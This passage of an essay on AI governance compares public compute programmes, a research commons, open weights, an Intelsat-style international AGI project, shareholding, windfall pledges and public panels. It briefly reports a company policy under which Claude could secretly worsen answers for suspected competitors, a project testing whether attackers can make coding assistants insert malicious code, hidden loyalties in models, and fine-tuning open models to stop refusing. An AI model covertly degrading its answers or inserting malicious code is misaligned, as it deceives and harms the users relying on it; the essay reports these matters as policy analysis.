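| US National AI Research Resource | Access | A US science agency | $35 million over five years for coordination; agencies and companies supply the chips |
| European "AI gigafactories" | Access | The companies that build them, with governments as customers | €30 billion planned, about a third of it public |
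| Research commons | Access and research decisions | Undecided | About $1.1 billion a year for 1% of the leading developers' chips |
| Open weights | Access to finished models | Nobody, after release | The developer pays for training |
| International project | Decisions, ownership and proceeds | Member governments | Perhaps $1 trillion for one training run by 2030 |
| Wide shareholding | Ownership and proceeds | Company boards | The price of the shares |
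| Windfall pledge | Proceeds | Whoever distributes the money | Nothing until profits are enormous |
| Public panels | Advice on decisions | Whoever commissions them | $1 million for ten experiments in 2023 |

### Public computing power

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, launched the National AI Research Resource as a pilot in January 2024. It gives researchers outside the big companies access to chips, data and models. By September 2026 it had supported more than 800 projects, according to NSF. Its private partners include Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, and it is becoming a permanent part of NSF, as Government Executive (2026) reports.

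NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes some projects on questions with few paying customers. One team is training a model to identify crop pests, and another is building software to plan radiotherapy for cervical cancer. Researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette tested whether an attacker could make coding assistants insert malicious code into normal-looking output. Frontier developers use such assistants to build their next models, so this project examined a possible weakness in automated research.

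NSF picked these examples to promote the programme, but they are reasonable evidence that public compute can change which research gets done. However, there is little of it. NSF is paying the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run an operations centre for the resource, according to Bruch (2026). Anthropic spent that much on compute every 17 hours in the first half of 2026. The award pays for coordination and support, so a fairer comparison is with NSF's entire 2026 budget, which covers many branches of science. That budget was $8.75 billion, slightly less than Anthropic spent on compute in those six months. The president has asked Congress for only about $4.0 billion for NSF in 2027, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*.

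The U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act* (2026), a bill introduced in April, would have an NSF office run a shared AI research resource. Researchers at universities, nonprofits, government bodies and some small businesses would apply with their own questions, and officials would choose among them. But the bill doesn't specify an amount of funding, and the office could rely heavily on donations.

Donors can influence research without choosing projects. Nvidia has pledged $1 billion over five years for American science. Lilly (2026) points out in *NVIDIA's $1 Billion Plan Aims To Supercharge America's AI Science Race* that, as a result, the next generation of scientists will build mostly on Nvidia's chips and software.

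In July 2026 the European Union invited groups of companies to build up to seven AI gigafactories, which are very large data centres for AI. Public bodies would contribute up to €10 billion and private investors at least €20 billion, according to ERA Portal Austria's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026). The companies would run the sites, while the EU's supercomputing body and participating countries would buy computing time from them, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). The European Commission expects to choose the winners in early 2027.

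Even the full €30 billion, spread over several years, is less than OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026 alone. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, objects that firm commitments come to only about €1 billion and that the chips will still be American. The companies also have to recover their investment, so much of the capacity will probably go to profitable work. TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* reports that Deutsche Telekom, a possible bidder, is still wary of the economics. In a letter about the plan, EAIF (2026) asked the EU to give priority to European start-ups, small firms and research institutions, so that publicly funded capacity does not go to the big cloud providers it should counterbalance.

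None of these programmes depends on a company slowing down, so rivalry between developers cannot break them as it could a pacing agreement, but it does make them more expensive. According to Antena 3's *O companie nouă donează Casei Albe 100 de milioane de dolari*, large providers often prefer long contracts with the biggest AI developers, which leaves researchers and smaller companies struggling to get capacity.

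### A commons for frontier research

In July 2026, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, called for a "research commons" in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. It would give scientists from many institutions frontier-scale compute, leading models and engineering support without their having to join a private company. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for it.

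He argues that people worried about misuse now treat concentrated power as a safety measure, although it lets a few companies decide which lines of research are allowed. Aviation and medicine became safer because many people could look for mistakes and challenge assumptions, and he expects the same of AI. He also compares AI with the internet, where open technical standards let people build new services without a telephone company's permission. The comparison is weaker on cost, because a frontier model costs billions of dollars, while anyone could set up a website cheaply.

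Konwinski concedes that a commons could not match the largest developers' budgets. He hopes that scarcity would push its researchers towards model designs, safety methods and tests that the companies overlook. He does not give a price or say who would govern it. A modest commons might have one per cent of the compute that the five leading developers used at the end of 2025, equivalent to about 61,000 H100 chips. Renting these at an assumed $2 per chip-hour would cost about $1.1 billion a year.

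OpenAI planned to spend $1.1 billion on compute every eight days in 2026, so the commons could not compete to build the strongest model. But the same amount is about one and a half times what Anthropic would spend on compute for safety work in a year, if it kept spending at its early 2026 rate and safety's share stayed at 6%. Public money adds more to research on questions the companies neglect, because they spend so little on them.

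Choosing those questions would require a body that companies could not easily capture. If companies supplied most of the chips and models, researchers might avoid projects that would embarrass their donors. The commons would also need strong agents to automate its research, and for now it would have to get the best ones from the companies it was meant to be independent of.

### Who may use the strongest models?

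Open weights solve part of this problem because a developer cannot take back a model that people have downloaded. Outsiders can study its inner workings, adapt it to a neglected problem and keep using it after the developer loses interest. But they still have no say in what the developer trains next or whether it releases the result. A public project can also produce open models. NSF says it is putting $75 million, and Nvidia $77 million, into a project to build open models for science, led by the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI.

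The same permanence is also an argument against openness. A company that hosts its own model can watch for attacks, ban a user or repair a safeguard. It can't do any of this when the model runs on someone else's computer, where the user can also train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Open models are only months behind closed ones, so a dangerous ability in a closed model may soon be available to everyone.

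The risk of releasing a model openly depends on what the model can do. Defenders can also use an open model that finds software faults, but one that helps design a virus may give an attacker a head start of months or years, because vaccines take time to test and manufacture. Openness is easier to justify for most models than for those that could help someone make a biological weapon. Konwinski himself rejects "openness at all costs". A commons could give vetted researchers supervised access to a dangerous model without publishing its weights.

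Under supervised access, however, the owner can still refuse access. In June 2026 SpaceX agreed to pay $60 billion for the start-up behind Cursor, a popular coding tool that offered models from several developers. According to Fortune (2026), the purchase gave SpaceX a coding agent to compete with OpenAI's and Anthropic's. In late August OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying Cursor with models on 12 November and would not provide any future ones.

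OpenAI restricted access to its models in Cursor after SpaceX acquired the company. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that it could not trust SpaceX to follow its terms of use, because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before. Musk had admitted under oath that xAI, now part of SpaceX, violated OpenAI's terms. But OpenAI also sells a rival coding agent, Codex, and IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) concludes that access to models has become a competitive weapon. Both distrust and competition may have motivated the decision. Developers could still use OpenAI models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly.

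OpenAI gave the longest notice its contract provided, about eleven weeks. A university team halfway through a two-year project could lose its main research tool just as quickly under a similar contract. Anthropic had a policy that applied more directly to research and could secretly worsen Claude's answers to users who seemed to be training competing AI systems. Konwinski reports that the company dropped the policy after researchers criticised it.

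An access programme would be more secure if it guaranteed long notice periods and let an independent body rule on refusals. Competition makes companies unlikely to offer these terms voluntarily, especially to anyone who might help a rival. A government could require them by law, or as a condition when it buys access for researchers.

### How countries voted in Intelsat

The member countries of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, share decisions as well as equipment. Each country has one vote on CERN's council, and committees of scientists assess proposed experiments. The laboratory costs a little over a billion Swiss francs a year. But CERN publishes its results and has no product to sell, whereas AI is commercially valuable and some AI research results would be dangerous to publish.

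Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) proposes a more commercial precedent. The US and its allies founded Intelsat in 1964 to own a global system of communications satellites. Members invested in the system, paid for what they used and received returns, while private companies competed to build the technology.

Votes depended on how much each country was expected to use the system. The US started with 60.1%, and the rules for admitting new members kept its share from falling below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% on top of the American votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so the US also needed some European support. If members could not agree within 60 days on certain matters, such as budgets and launches, the extra requirement dropped to 8.5%, so Europe could delay those decisions but not block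 them alone. New agreements in 1973 capped the American share at 40%.

The creation of Intelsat, a joint satellite project that covered the whole world by 1969, changed which technology got built. The telephone company AT&T had planned a system of medium-altitude satellites mainly for rich countries. Through Intelsat, the US government instead got geostationary satellites, which stay above the same point on Earth and need simpler ground stations. This made it easier to serve developing countries, where the US wanted more influence. A joint project can therefore redirect research, but in this case the US, as the dominant member, mostly chose the direction.

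Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) bases a plan on this precedent. The founding members would be the US, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The US would have 52% of the votes and the other eight founders would share 15%, with the rest reserved for other countries and investors. The US could win ordinary votes by itself, but major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine.

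Suppose every share carries a vote and the eight smaller founders have equal shares. The US and five of them would meet the second condition but have only about 61% of the votes, so they would need another five or six percentage points. The other shareholders could never pass anything without the US, because together they have only 48%.

The plan would give allies far more influence over how people use AI than over what gets researched. Its list of major decisions includes the aims built into models, the release of weights and deployment, but not research priorities, so the US could apparently set those alone. The project would hire one or more companies to do the work, perhaps Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Their staff and agents would presumably keep choosing many of the experiments.

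The project would largely forbid competition so that it could survive. Members would ban frontier training outside the project, and countries that refused to stop such training would lose access to AI-related trade. Leaders of every founding country could switch off the project's data centres, half of which would be in the US. Forethought also wants to encrypt the models and divide them among the founders, so that no country could take them for itself.

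The US would have reasons to accept this plan even though its companies already lead. It would keep most of the control while sharing the costs. It also needs its allies, since the Netherlands makes the machines that produce advanced chips. But governments owned much of the satellite technology of the 1960s, including all the rockets, whereas private companies own most AI chips today. The military value of AI would also make governments more reluctant to share it. The plan's author calls it tentative and probably wrong in many details.

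### One project or several?

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a single Western project with several competing ones. A single project would have no Western rival to race, though regulation could also reduce racing among several. It might have a longer lead over China, which would give it more time for precautions, or it might prompt China to speed up. A single project would have fewer sites to defend against theft, but spies would have more reason to target it.

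The clearest difference between a single project and several competing ones is how much power they concentrate. Without rivals, a project has less reason to sell its best models widely, and fewer outsiders have the expertise to expose a hidden loyalty or other abuse. A single project would also be closer to the US government. Its founders could write checks and balances into its rules, but a powerful project might later ignore them.

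This comparison tentatively favours several projects. The later plan tentatively favours an international one, partly because countries that fear one another will insist on safeguards. An international project would address some of the worry about a single government, but a coalition can also agree to exclude everyone else. Having only one project would also reduce the variety of research. If it wrongly dismissed a promising safety method, there might be no rival to try it.

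### Shares and windfalls

Bostrom proposes letting companies build advanced AI while encouraging people around the world to own shares in those companies. The companies would need stronger corporate governance, and governments would set rules for responsible development. He argues that this is more practical than copying CERN or Intelsat, especially if advanced AI arrives soon.

Wide shareholding fits easily with competition, since companies already sell shares to raise money. It would also carry over existing wealth inequality, because people without savings cannot buy shares. A government could buy shares for its citizens, but at a valuation of $2 trillion, 1% of Anthropic would cost about $20 billion, more than twice NSF's annual budget. Shareholders would profit from the research without directing it, and they would gain if their company outcompeted its rivals.

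A windfall pledge shares a company's profits without requiring anyone to buy its stock. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposed that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any profits that are extraordinarily large relative to world output. If world output is $120 trillion, a company might pledge 1% of its profits between $120 billion and $1.2 trillion (0.1% and 1% of world output) and 20% of its profits above $1.2 trillion. It would then owe $0.8 billion on profits of $200 billion, and about $171 billion on profits of $2 trillion.

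Such a pledge would be harder to keep than to make, because a company gives up almost nothing while it is still competing. From 2019 OpenAI limited its first investors to a return of 100 times their money, with anything beyond that going to its nonprofit. It abandoned the cap in October 2025, after SoftBank had made part of a large investment conditional on a restructuring. The nonprofit instead received ordinary shares, which may prove valuable but do not entitle it to all returns above a limit.

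Both arrangements change research only when somebody spends the proceeds on it, and by then the company would already have chosen the technology that produced the windfall.

### Asking the public

AI companies have tried asking the public how models should behave. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. About half of the public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's own. Anthropic trained a model on the public's principles and found it about as capable as one trained on the company's, and less biased on a standard test. That year, OpenAI also gave ten teams $100,000 each to test other democratic methods.

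These trials show that public input can affect a finished model at little cost, but the participants did not decide what either company would research. Britain offers a better precedent. In 2008 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public research funder, consulted citizens about nanotechnology in medicine before choosing which projects to support. The citizens cared particularly about preventing disease and diagnosing it early, and the council took this into account in its call for proposals.

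The council could act on the advice because it controlled the money and had no competitors. A citizens' assembly could advise a public computing programme in the same way. Its members would need time to learn about the options and would need to hear from experts who disagreed, or they might just approve what the organisers proposed.

An AI company under pressure from rivals would probably ignore advice that is expensive to follow, but it could commit a small share of its compute in advance to research directed by outsiders. One per cent of Anthropic's compute for research and internal use was worth about $59 million in the first half of 2026. A randomly chosen panel could divide that share among projects proposed by outside scientists, with Anthropic's agents running the experiments. This would set the company back very little against its rivals.
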